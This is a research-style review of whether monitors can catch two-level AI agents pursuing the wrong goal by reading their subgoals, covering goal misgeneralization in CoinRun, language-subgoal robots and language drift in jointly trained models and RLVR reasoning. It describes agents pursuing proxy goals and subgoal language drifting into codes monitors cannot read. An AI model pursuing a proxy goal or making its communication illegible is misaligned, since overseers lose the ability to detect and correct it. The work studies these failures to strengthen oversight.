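# Inspecting the subgoals of two-level AI agents to detect pursuit of the wrong goal

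## Two-level agents, goal misgeneralization and what a monitor can see

Some AI agents make decisions at two levels. A high-level controller picks an intermediate target, called a subgoal, and a low-level policy works out the actions that reach it. In a household robot, the controller might issue "pick up the plate" and the low-level policy would turn those words into arm movements. The idea goes back decades in reinforcement learning, and several recent robot systems use it.

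An agent can learn good skills but the wrong goal during training, and people may not notice until circumstances change. In a two-level agent, the goal affects behaviour only through the subgoals, so a monitor (a person or program that reads the subgoals) might spot the error before the agent acts on it.

### How the two levels divide the work

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, pushing it towards behaviour that collects more reward. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to actions. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later.

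An ordinary "flat" agent has a single policy. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe a two-level agent as a pair of policies. Every $c$ steps, the high-level policy, or controller, samples a subgoal $g$ from $\pi_{hi}(g \mid s)$, where $s$ is the current state. The low-level policy then samples actions from $\pi_{lo}(a \mid s, g)$ for the next $c$ steps, with $g$ held fixed.

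The two levels usually learn from different rewards. In the training method of *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the controller receives the reward from the environment. In the formulation of Nachum and colleagues, the low-level policy receives $-D(f(s'), g)$ for a step that ends in state $s'$, where $f$ turns the state into a list of numbers, $D$ measures distance and $g$ is the subgoal. This reward increases as the policy gets closer to the subgoal, whatever the subgoal is for. So if training instils a mistaken idea of the task, the controller is the obvious place to look for it.

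The subgoal $g$ can be a sentence, the identity of a learned skill, or a vector of numbers, and the channel that carries it is the subgoal interface. Nachum and colleagues treat $g$ less as a target state than as an identifier for whatever low-level behaviour it triggers. This matters for reading subgoals, because one that looks like a location to reach may in practice be a code for a behaviour.

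In current robotics, the interface between the two levels is often plain language. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes two such systems. In Hi Robot, a model that handles images and text breaks a task into steps for a separate low-level policy. In $\pi_{0.5}$, one network first predicts a subtask in words and then the movements. The survey also notes that reasoning inside a single policy is not by itself a hierarchical interface. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes such systems in the same notation as the older work. One policy selects an instruction, the other maps the instruction and camera image to an action, and either a success detector or a fixed timer triggers a request for a new instruction. In *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026), the low-level policy receives the generated subtask as its language command at every step.

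*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, suggests that hierarchy could give people an interpretable interface for alignment, since a subgoal such as "reach the stairs" is much easier to follow than the forces on a robot's joints. It rightly adds that not every hierarchical algorithm produces behaviour that people can interpret.

### Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun

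A monitor would be looking for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

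The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which were varied enough for it to learn to handle levels it had never seen. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still jumped and dodged well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The reward function was correct throughout, but "go right" earned the same reward as "get the coin" in every training level, which makes it a proxy goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for two goals that no behaviour in training can tell apart. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. An agent that pursued the coin but could not climb to it would not be a case of goal misgeneralization.

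When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and raising that share helped further. Even the agent that had never seen a displaced coin in training missed it somewhat less often than a policy that ignored coins would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

The same experiment shows that a monitor needs to read the component that drives an agent's behaviour. The agent consisted of an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Across 950 game images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. This suggests that the end wall was the critic's proxy. To test whether the actor shared it, the researchers made the wall permeable. An actor pursuing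 the wall would have stopped there, but this one walked through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Inspecting the critic would therefore have given a monitor the wrong answer about the agent's goal.

Monitoring a flat agent from outside has not worked well either. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever its choice of action looked uncertain. The agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Asking when the agent's internal representation indicated an unusual observation did about as well as asking at random, and the researchers concluded that the representation probably did not capture the coin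 at all. This conclusion is a little hard to reconcile with the slight pull in the earlier experiment, but either way the network contained little that an alarm could detect.

### When training produces the wrong goal

The later paper *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) sorts levels by whether they separate the proxy goal from the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a constant $C$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share in deployment, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

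A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the proxy-pursuing policy is an acceptable result, and in deployment it can lose more than $\beta C$. The theorem shows only that this can happen; whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

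The proposed remedy changes what training aims for. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score on a level $\theta$ and the score the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward under the true goal. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret against an adversary that is free to choose the levels. In the basic version of the theory the policy can see which level it is in, so a policy with zero regret everywhere exists. Anything within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the mix in deployment. Put informally, if the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese.

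The experiments used three maze games, again with flat agents. In two of the games, standard training misgeneralized until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, and in the third until about 1% were. In the game where the cheese usually sits in a corner, all the regret-based methods avoided misgeneralizing when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while standard training did not. The strongest method combined an adversary that edits levels with a calculation of the exact best score, and it avoided misgeneralizing at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested. Without that exact calculation, the same adversary did worse than standard training in a game of keys and chests, because its estimates of regret were biased.

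These methods require training to include levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, or an adversary that can generate such levels, and the reward must be correct on those levels. Where a developer cannot meet these conditions, checking the trained agent is still useful.

There is also some reason to expect a wrong goal to affect subgoals consistently. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained single-level agents in mazes to seek objects of a given colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects they had not been trained to choose between. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals learned early in training also persisted after later training on a different target. Nobody has shown that controllers behave similarly. If they do, a controller with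 a misgeneralized goal would issue consistently skewed subgoals, and its latest training task would be a poor guide to the goal it pursues.

### A two-level coin agent

Langosco and colleagues trained a flat agent that mapped screen images to actions, with no controller and no subgoals to read. The running example will be an imagined two-level version of that agent.

The two-level agent's low-level policy can reliably jump, climb and walk. Its controller trained on levels where the coin always lay at the end, and it has learned the goal "reach the right-hand end". If the coin is instead on a ledge halfway along, the controller issues "jump the gap" and then "walk to the end wall", without the "climb to the ledge" that a controller with the intended goal would issue at some point. A monitor that knows where the coin is could raise the alarm while the agent is still standing under the ledge,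 well before the flat agent of Trinh and colleagues tended to ask for help.

Better skills would not correct the coin agent's goal. With an improved jump, it would just reach the end wall more reliably. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a similar point in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. If an agent plans with a learned model of the world and its learned reward is biased, a better world model can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

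### Wrong subgoals and badly executed ones

When a two-level agent fails, either level may be at fault. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the distinction between capability and goal failures to subgoals, separating how competently the agent carries out a target from whether the target is valid.

One way to locate the fault is to replace the controller's subgoals with known good ones. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) did this on a simulated pushing task where the subgoals were learned vectors. The agent's success rate rose from 38.7% with the high-level planner's own subgoals to 73.3% with subgoals taken from real recorded trajectories. The low-level planner was the same in both cases, so most of the fault lay at the higher level. The high-level search had found plans whose predicted end points looked excellent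 but whose first steps were poor targets for control.

That hierarchical agent's planner was aiming at the right end state but produced bad subgoals because it searched badly. The swap shows which level failed, but not why.

A fault in one level can also look like a fault in the other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when the low-level policy cannot reliably carry out a subgoal, the controller may learn strange behaviour to compensate, and it advises testing the low-level skills separately before concluding that the controller is at fault. If the coin agent's jump always fell short, a controller that was correctly pursuing the coin might learn to set targets beyond it. A monitor would see these odd subgoals and could wrongly suspect that the controller was pursuing the wrong goal.

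Automatic filters for bad subgoals exist, but they address a narrower problem. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) trained an add-on evaluator that estimates whether the agent can reach a proposed target within a given number of steps, so that the agent can reject unreachable ones. The evaluator would not reject the misgeneralized coin controller's subgoals, such as "Walk to the end wall", because the agent can reach them. Someone therefore has to judge what the subgoals are for.

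### Three conditions for catching the controller

Reading subgoals would expose the coin controller if three things hold.

- **The monitor can tell what the subgoal means.** This is legibility, how readily an observer can tell what outcome a single subgoal asks for. "Walk to the end wall" is easy. "Skill 3" needs a key, and a list of 16 numbers needs some kind of decoder.
- **The low-level policy acts on it.** This is subgoal faithfulness, the degree to which the stated subgoal causes the behaviour and matches it. If the controller issues "climb to the ledge" and the agent walks on to the wall regardless, the monitor has read a reassuring message with no bearing on events.
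- **The wrong goal calls for different subgoals from the right one.** A distinguishing subgoal is one that the intended goal and the proxy goal call for with different probability. While the coin lies at the end of the level there may be none, since both goals require the same jumps.

Each of the three conditions can fail on its own, and for this controller one failure is enough to spoil the check. No published study seems to test all three together on an agent that has learned a wrong goal. The evidence comes from related experiments on hierarchical agents, the written reasoning of language models, and people reading plans. How far a result applies here depends on which of these it tested.

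## Subgoals written in language

How much a monitor can learn from a subgoal written in plain words depends on how training links those words to outcomes, and designers have linked them in several ways.

### Hierarchical Abstraction with Language

*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Hierarchical Abstraction with Language (HAL). Its agent pushes coloured objects around a simulated table until they form a required arrangement, such as a row ordered by colour. Each subgoal describes in words how two objects should be positioned relative to each other.

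The method starts from a checker, written $\Psi(s,g)$, which returns 1 if state $s$ satisfies instruction $g$ and 0 otherwise. A person or an image-reading model could act as the checker, but the experiments used a short program that looked up the objects' positions. The checker is useful to a monitor because it defines what each instruction means, so "red ball to the right of purple ball" describes exactly the states for which the program returns 1.

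The low-level policy learns from the checker. Its simplest reward is $\Psi(s_{t+1},g)$, where $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action. A stricter version pays only when the action itself made the instruction true:

$$R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \Psi(s_t,g)=0 \text{ and } \Psi(s_{t+1},g)=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An untrained policy rarely earns this reward, since random pushes seldom carry out the current instruction. Partial credit for coming close would help, but it is hard to define a distance between sentences. Jiang and colleagues instead used hindsight instruction relabelling, which turns a failed attempt at one instruction into a successful example of another. For example, if the instruction is to put the cyan ball behind the green one and the agent instead knocks the red ball in front of the blue one, the algorithm lists the statements that have just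 become true. It then stores the same push a second time with a reward of 1, as if the instruction had been "red ball in front of blue ball". It also rewards earlier pushes for statements that came true later in the episode, with a reward that shrinks with the delay.

The controller starts learning only after the low-level policy is trained. It picks an instruction, the low-level policy follows it for five steps, and the controller picks again. The controller's task reward changes only when all the required relations hold at once. HAL learned three tasks with a single low-level policy. A flat agent learned two of them, and two earlier hierarchical methods learned none, though they also lacked HAL's language supervision.

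Training the levels separately also prevents the controller's reward from changing what the words mean. The low-level policy learned only from the checker, so the controller's reward could not affect how it responds to a given sentence.

### The same instructions without the words

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the words themselves helped. They compressed each of 600 instructions into a vector from which a decoder could recover the sentence perfectly. The vectors held the same information as the sentences but lacked their visible structure of reusable words. The table gives the average number of instructions each low-level policy completed in a 100-step episode.

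| Instructions tested | Sentences | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 21.5 | 6.3 |
| Random held-out set | 21.5 | 5.8 |
| Held-out set with "red" in the first half of the instruction, where training had none | 8.1 | 0.8 |

A policy acting at random completed about 0.2. The researchers also tried giving every instruction its own arbitrary code, which worked as well as language or better when there were few codes, but got worse as the number grew. With sentences, by contrast, performance improved when paraphrases expanded the set to more than 10,000.

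Developers therefore have a practical reason, apart from oversight, to choose a readable interface. But the experiment measured how well a low-level policy learns. It does not show that a monitor could read only sentences, since anyone with the decoder could have turned the vectors back into exactly the same text.

HAL's controller chose from a list of 80 instructions, or 240 in a version with more varied objects, instead of composing its own. Composing instructions would be hard to learn, because reinforcement learning finds good outputs by trial and error and few strings of words make a coherent instruction. To get around this, Jiang and colleagues trained a generator that turned ten numbers into a sentence, and let the controller choose the numbers. This worked about as well as the list on one sorting task, but the generator tended to leave out some kinds of sentence.

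A monitor can read all 80 instructions on the menu beforehand and use the checker to settle any doubt about what one means. But the controller can express only the subgoals on the menu. It also picks each instruction as a separate item without using the wording, so replacing the sentences with numbers would make no difference to its choices.

### What a sentence adds to a target state

Many hierarchical agents use a target state as the subgoal, which is a full description of how things should be. In the ball-pushing task, that could be ten numbers giving the positions of five balls. A reader cannot tell which of these numbers matter. The controller may have selected them only to get the red ball to the right of the purple one.

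A sentence $g$ instead describes the set of all states $s$ for which $\Psi(s,g)=1$. For example, "a red ball is in front of a blue cube" is true of infinitely many arrangements, which can look very different because the sentence specifies only the feature they share.

In the coin game, a monitor needs subgoals that distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end wall, and language can express that distinction. The coin lies at the end wall in training levels, so a target state giving that position fits either goal. An agent at that position satisfies both "touch the coin" and "walk to the end wall", but the two phrases describe different regions, and the agent can satisfy one without the other once someone moves the coin.

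### Sentences learned from people

HAL's designers had to write a menu of subgoals, but human instructions can supply that vocabulary instead. For *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) recorded pairs of people in a simulated 3D world. One person, the setter, watched and typed instructions while the other, the solver, controlled the character. The tasks were similar to the coin game. A golden apple lay behind a gate, and the character had to place an object of the right colour on a sensor to open it.

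The low-level policy learned to imitate what solvers did after each instruction, and the researchers then froze it. The controller learned from the setters. It writes its own sentence every eight time steps, and its training combines two objectives:

$$\mathcal{L}=w_{BC}\,\mathcal{L}_{BC}+w_{RL}\,\mathcal{L}_{RL}$$

The first term rewards matching what the setter typed in the same situation, and the second rewards success at the task. With either term alone, the controller learned none of the four tasks in the training time allowed. The agent did best when the two terms had comparable weights. When one outweighed the other by 1,000 to 1, the agent managed the easy tasks but not the hard ones. Imitation seems to have given the controller sensible sentences from which to start exploring, which HAL's controller lacked.

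Because the low-level policy was frozen, only instructions in ordinary human usage had any effect, so the two levels could not develop a private code. This removes one cause of language drift, in which words can change meaning when training rewards results.

Even so, a monitor would learn little from many of the controller's sentences. "Move back", for example, is easy to understand but fits almost any goal. The controller issued "Drop it" and general movement commands like this one much more often on the hard tasks. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that it was correcting the low-level policy's mistakes and looking around for the right key.

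Earlier work has used this approach. *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* trained an instructor and an executor on 76,000 pairs of instructions and executions from people playing a strategy game. *Interactive Hierarchical Guidance using Language* (2021) noted that an expert can oversee the planner by watching its commands and replacing a bad one with a better sentence.

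### Hi Robot

Recent robots use the same division in vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn images and text into movements. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), for example, separates predicting subtasks in words from generating continuous motion.

Hi Robot (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses two models of about the same size to carry out people's requests. The controller reads the camera images and the user's request, and writes a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The low-level policy receives the images, the robot's joint positions and that command in place of the user's request. The controller runs again after one second, or immediately if the user speaks, while the low-level policy produces movements at a much higher rate.

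A user can correct the robot mid-task. During one table-clearing task, a user said "that's not trash" and the robot put the bowl back down. The controller can also write a spoken reply, but the system removes it before passing the command to the low-level policy. A monitor should therefore read the command rather than the reply.

In the evaluation, a person did something close to a monitor's job, judging whether each command fitted both the user's request and the scene. This evaluator judged 20 trials per task for each method without knowing which method was running. Hi Robot's accuracy on this measure averaged over 40% higher than that of a system using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, as the controller. Some of GPT-4o's errors were obvious from the text alone, such as "pick up bermuda triangle". Flat policies produced no commands, so the evaluator had to guess their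 intent from the robot's movements.

In one comparison, the controller appeared to pursue the wrong goal. Most of the variety in its training data came from plausible user requests that a model had invented for recorded robot skills. Without that synthetic data, the controller still issued commands that suited the scene, but it ignored what the user had ruled out and put pickles in a sandwich for someone who had asked for none. "Pick up the pickles" is a sensible command in a kitchen, so only a reader who knew about the request could tell that it was wrong. This is only an analogy to goal misgeneralization, because the controller was trained by imitation and its error was a failure to follow instructions.

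A flat policy trained on the same synthetic data as Hi Robot often went back to clearing everything off the table. When an expert typed the commands in place of the controller, Hi Robot's low-level policy worked almost flawlessly. This suggests that most failures began in the controller, whose commands a monitor could read.

In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), the low-level policy receives the overall instruction as well as the generated subtask, so its actions can more easily depart from the subtask's wording.

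### Steerable Policies

Ordinary task language is often too coarse to control a robot well. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) therefore trained what they call Steerable Policies, in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*. These low-level policies accept six styles of command:

- a whole task, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
- a subtask, such as "reach for the carrot"
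- a basic motion, such as "move left"
- a path for the gripper, as a list of points in the camera image
- a point to act on, such as "grasp the object at [x, y]"
- a mixture of these

The team used other AI models to expand 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands, then tested two kinds of controller. The first, a model fine-tuned for the job, wrote a short rationale and then a command for the robot to follow for five steps. Its success rate across a set of manipulation tasks was 84.6%, compared with 50.5% for a standard policy. The second, Google's Gemini 3.0 without special training, reviewed its earlier commands and their results before issuing a new command every 20 steps. On longer tasks, it completed 84% of the required steps when it could choose among most of the command styles, compared with 64% when it could use only subtasks.

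The gap came from the controller's options for correcting mistakes. When told to "grasp the screw", the low-level policy sometimes failed to recognise the screw and picked up something else. A controller limited to subtasks could only tell it to drop the object and then repeat the failed command. A controller with more styles of command could steer the gripper towards the screw by direction or by pointing.

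This success makes inspection somewhat harder. When people acted as the controller and could use only one style, basic motions worked best overall, and task and subtask commands were not the best on any group of tasks. Yet "grasp the screw" reveals much more about a goal than "move up and left", and a monitor who cannot see the image cannot interpret a pair of image coordinates.

The rationales could fill the gap, but they may not reflect the real causes of the controller's commands. A model wrote the rationales in the training data already knowing which subtask came next, so the controller learned to produce plausible justifications, and nothing in that procedure checked whether they were accurate. The rationales do seem to affect behaviour, since a controller trained without them succeeded 66.7% of the time.

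### Searching before committing in $\tau_0$-VLA

Most controllers write one subgoal and send it. In $\tau_0$-VLA, Cai and colleagues let the controller compare alternatives first when it is unsure. At each decision, a proposal model writes notes on the scene, an updated memory of progress and a subtask. If the model assigned high enough probabilities to its own words, the subtask goes straight to the low-level policy. Otherwise a search begins:

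1. The proposal model generates several candidate subtasks.
2. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, draws the camera image that each candidate should lead to.
3. A value model grades each candidate on a five-level scale from clearly wrong to clearly correct.
4. The search keeps the best-scoring candidates and may extend them with further imagined subtasks.
5. A final model reads the surviving plans and writes the subtask, which need not be one of the candidates.

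The researchers tested the search on a task in which a robot sorts four books by height, starting from arrangements that were not in the training data. The controller chose the right next subtask 74.0% of the time with the search and 50.0% without it. With the search, physical robots succeeded at sorting books in 9 of 10 trials, up from 6, and at making milk tea in 7 of 10, up from 5. The samples are small, but results improved on all three tasks tested this way.

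A monitor could also read the memory to learn things that the camera image does not show. For example, when the robot cooks eggs with tomato, it has to add salt once, which barely changes how the food looks. Without a controller, the same low-level policy never completed this task in ten trials, and tended to add salt repeatedly or not at all. With the written memory, the robot succeeded four times.

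The controller refreshes the subtask about once a second, while the low-level policy acts about 30 times a second on the latest stored text. If a new subtask is late, the robot continues with the old one. To stop a bad subgoal before the robot acts on it, a monitor would have to check the new subtask before it is stored.

The designs differ in how much text they offer and how often:

| System | Text available to a monitor | How often it changes |
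|---|---|---|
| HAL (Jiang and colleagues) | One instruction from a menu of 80 or 240 | Every 5 steps |
| Subgoals from people (Ahuja and colleagues) | A freely written instruction | Every 8 steps |
| Hi Robot (Shi and colleagues) | A short command, sometimes with a spoken reply | Every second, or when the user speaks |
| Steerable Policies (Chen and colleagues) | A rationale and a command | Every 5 or 20 steps |
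| $\tau_0$-VLA (Cai and colleagues) | Notes, memory and a subtask; during a search, also candidates, predicted images and scores | About every second |

### What the words leave out

Ahuja and colleagues call language a "lossy channel" because a description of behaviour discards a lot of detail. Some of that detail would matter to a monitor.

Subgoals written in language omit how an action should be done. HAL checks only the resulting scene, so a gentle nudge and a hard shove can earn the same reward. The subgoals also omit side effects. Pushing the red ball past the purple one may knock a third ball out of place, and the low-level policy is not penalized if the instruction did not mention that ball.

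A sentence may also leave unclear which object it refers to. If there are two bananas on the table, "pick up the banana" fits both. Chen and colleagues found that their policy filled in such missing details from patterns in its training data. Given the command "move left", a robot with an empty gripper typically moved left and down towards something it could grasp, while a robot already holding an object might move left and up towards a container. This often helped, but with a carrot and a cube both on the right, "move right" could send the robot to either, and the subgoal would not record which one the low-level policy chose.

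Even deciding whether two subgoals mean the same thing takes strict rules. To score $\tau_0$-VLA, Cai and colleagues had a language model compare each predicted subtask with the correct one. The two counted as equivalent only if they matched in arm, action, object, destination and any relevant physical state, and the model was not allowed to fill in missing details. A separate label covered valid steps that belonged earlier or later in the task. A monitor would need a similar category, or it would raise the alarm whenever a controller took steps in an unexpected but harmless order. People also make mistakes when they check plans, so careful wording does not guarantee a correct verdict.

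### The coin controller in words

Suppose the two-level coin agent has a HAL-style menu that includes "jump the gap", "climb to the ledge", "touch the coin" and "walk to the end wall". Its low-level policy learned to follow these instructions in levels with coins and ledges in many places. Its controller then trained only on levels with the coin at the end.

The controller could then settle on either "touch the coin" or "walk to the end wall". If it settled on the second, that phrase would give a monitor the same warning as before once the coin was moved to a ledge.

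If the controller settled on "touch the coin", the low-level policy would climb to the ledge and collect the coin, because it learned separately what the phrase means. The agent would do the right thing even though the controller's training never distinguished the coin from the wall. A good vocabulary might therefore prevent some cases of goal misgeneralization as well as expose them, although this is only a prediction about an imagined agent. It also depends on how the low-level policy was trained. If that policy had seen coins only beside end walls, "touch the coin" might send it to the wall, even though the subgoal's text would still look correct.

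Other interfaces would give the monitor different evidence. A controller that issued basic motions might produce "move right and jump", then "move right", which would not look suspicious until the agent had passed the ledge. A controller that searched like $\tau_0$-VLA might list both "climb to the ledge" and "walk to the end wall" as candidates. A value model trained on the same levels could well score the wall higher, so the search would not correct the goal. But the record would show that the controller had generated the ledge subgoal and rejected it, which is stronger evidence of a wrong goal than the final command alone.

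## How training changes what language subgoals mean

The phrase "climb to the ledge" helps a monitor only if it still means climbing to the ledge after training. In Hierarchical Abstraction with Language, the low-level policy learned the instructions separately, so the controller's reward could not change their meaning. Many other training setups lack this safeguard.

Suppose both levels of the coin agent train together on a shared reward for reaching the coin. The controller might start issuing "climb to the ledge" in places where the agent should walk right. If the low-level policy learns to walk right in response, the agent still gets the full reward. The reward depends only on where the agent ends up, so nothing corrects the mismatch between the words and the movement.

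### A translation game

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured this effect with two translation models. The first translated French sentences into English messages, and the second translated those messages into German. Both had already learned to translate using other data, so the messages started out as English. The researchers then trained the pair together on image captions. The English message resembles a subgoal because one model writes it, another acts on it, and only the final result counts. The models were not hierarchical agents, but the captions came with human English versions, which gave the researchers an exact standard for measuring drift.

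The first model learned by policy gradient, a common form of reinforcement learning. It sampled a message, received a reward, and then made the words in that message more likely if the reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. The reward was

$$R=\log p_B(\text{De}\mid\text{En})$$

where $p_B$ is the probability that the second model gives to the correct German sentence after reading the English message. Meanwhile, the second model learned to translate whatever messages it received.

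Lee and colleagues scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. One English message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The German translation mentioned a man even though the English message did not contain the word.

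Some words also acquired new meanings. One model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human version had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. This is worse for a monitor than the repeated "table", because a reader can see that the repetition is an error, but "a punk sitting" looks like a description of somebody else.

The researchers tried adding two terms to the reward. The first, $\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(\text{En})$, rewards messages that are likely English according to a language model. The second, $\beta_{G}\log p_{G}(\text{Img}\mid\text{En})$, rewards messages from which a separate model can pick out the captioned image. The second term provides visual grounding, which ties words to what is in a picture. The weights $\beta$ set the strength of each term.

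| Added to the reward | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| (Before joint training) | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Nothing | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The language model in these rows was trained on Wikipedia text. With a language model trained on image captions, the two terms together brought the English score up to 26.2, close to its initial value.

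The language-model term preserved grammar better than meaning because it scores a message without reference to the French sentence or the image, so any fluent sentence scores well, even a false one. With this term alone, the message described the old man as "in a jacket" and omitted that the jacket was black. Adding the grounding term restored the colour. The language model rated messages trained without grounding as slightly more fluent, even though they were further from the correct English, so a monitor should not take fluency as a sign that a subgoal means what it appears to mean.

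Grounding alone barely improved the English score, though BLEU mostly measures surface form and may understate how much meaning the messages kept. Both terms also improved the German. In this game, at least, keeping the messages readable did not reduce performance, perhaps because it narrowed the range of codes the models had to search.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman divided language drift into three kinds. In their game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener tries to pick the right one. Most of their speakers were built on a captioning model, and the reward depended on the listener's choice.

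| Kind of drift | What changes | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Messages stop being fluent or grammatical | "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated | Probability of the message under a general language model |
| Semantic | Words stop matching the scene | "tree" used for the ground | Probability under a model that also sees the image, or word overlap with human captions |
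| Pragmatic | Speaker and listener share an interpretation that people would not make | "Mike has a hat", when that is true of both scenes | Gap between success with the trained listener and success with people |

Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind of drift to detect, since the words can be fluent and true. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues allowed the speaker only to choose among captions that people had written for the correct image. When both agents could also adjust how they processed images, the trained listener chose correctly 96% of the time and human listeners 88%. Without that adjustment, people did slightly better than the trained listener. Given the caption "Mike has a hat", people had to guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the pair had attached some extra meaning to the sentence, such as the hat being yellow or even the brightness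 of the image.

This setup is close to a controller picking from a menu, so even human-written subgoals may not keep their intended meaning if the low-level policy is learning at the same time. The coin agent's menu might contain both "jump the gap" and "cross the gap". The two levels could come to use "jump the gap" when the agent should stop at the ledge afterwards and "cross the gap" when it should carry on to the wall. A monitor would treat the phrases as synonyms and miss the only sign of which goal the controller was pursuing.

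### Drift in the written reasoning of newer models

Those are early results, from small recurrent networks that exchanged single sentences. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied modern language models that write out their reasoning before answering. In the version of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) they studied, a model earns a reward for a correct final answer and none for its reasoning. The same model writes and uses the reasoning, so there is no separate low-level policy, but the reward constrains the intermediate text just as little.

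Sullivan and Koller define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\left(P^{HL}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $P^{HL}$ describes the reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt $x$, and $D_{KL}$ grows as the model gives less probability to what people would write. They prove that drift has no upper limit under RLVR, since a model can keep the same answers, and so the same reward, while its reasoning changes in any way at all. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts, does impose a finite limit. Neither theorem predicts how much drift will happen in practice.

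Sullivan and Koller also prove that a cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so the theorem does not by itself show that readable reasoning reduces accuracy. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that never did would be infinitely far from $P^{HL}$ even if its reasoning were perfectly readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that a model which wrote typical human mistakes and then gave correct answers would have changed what its reasoning meant. That reply seems right for problems that people usually get wrong, but the drift seems much less worrying for problems they usually get right. The paper does not test this theorem experimentally.

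The experiments used three small models, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, on school mathematics problems. The researchers trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with supervised fine-tuning. They counted a reasoning trace as legible to another model if that model could guess the coming answer from part of the trace, without seeing the question. They tested this with three other models, cutting each trace off at ten evenly spaced points.

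RLVR made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than supervised training did. The area between the two legibility curves was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma, where a negative number means the RLVR traces were less legible. For Qwen it was 0.02. Comparing versions of each model with similar accuracy gave much the same result.

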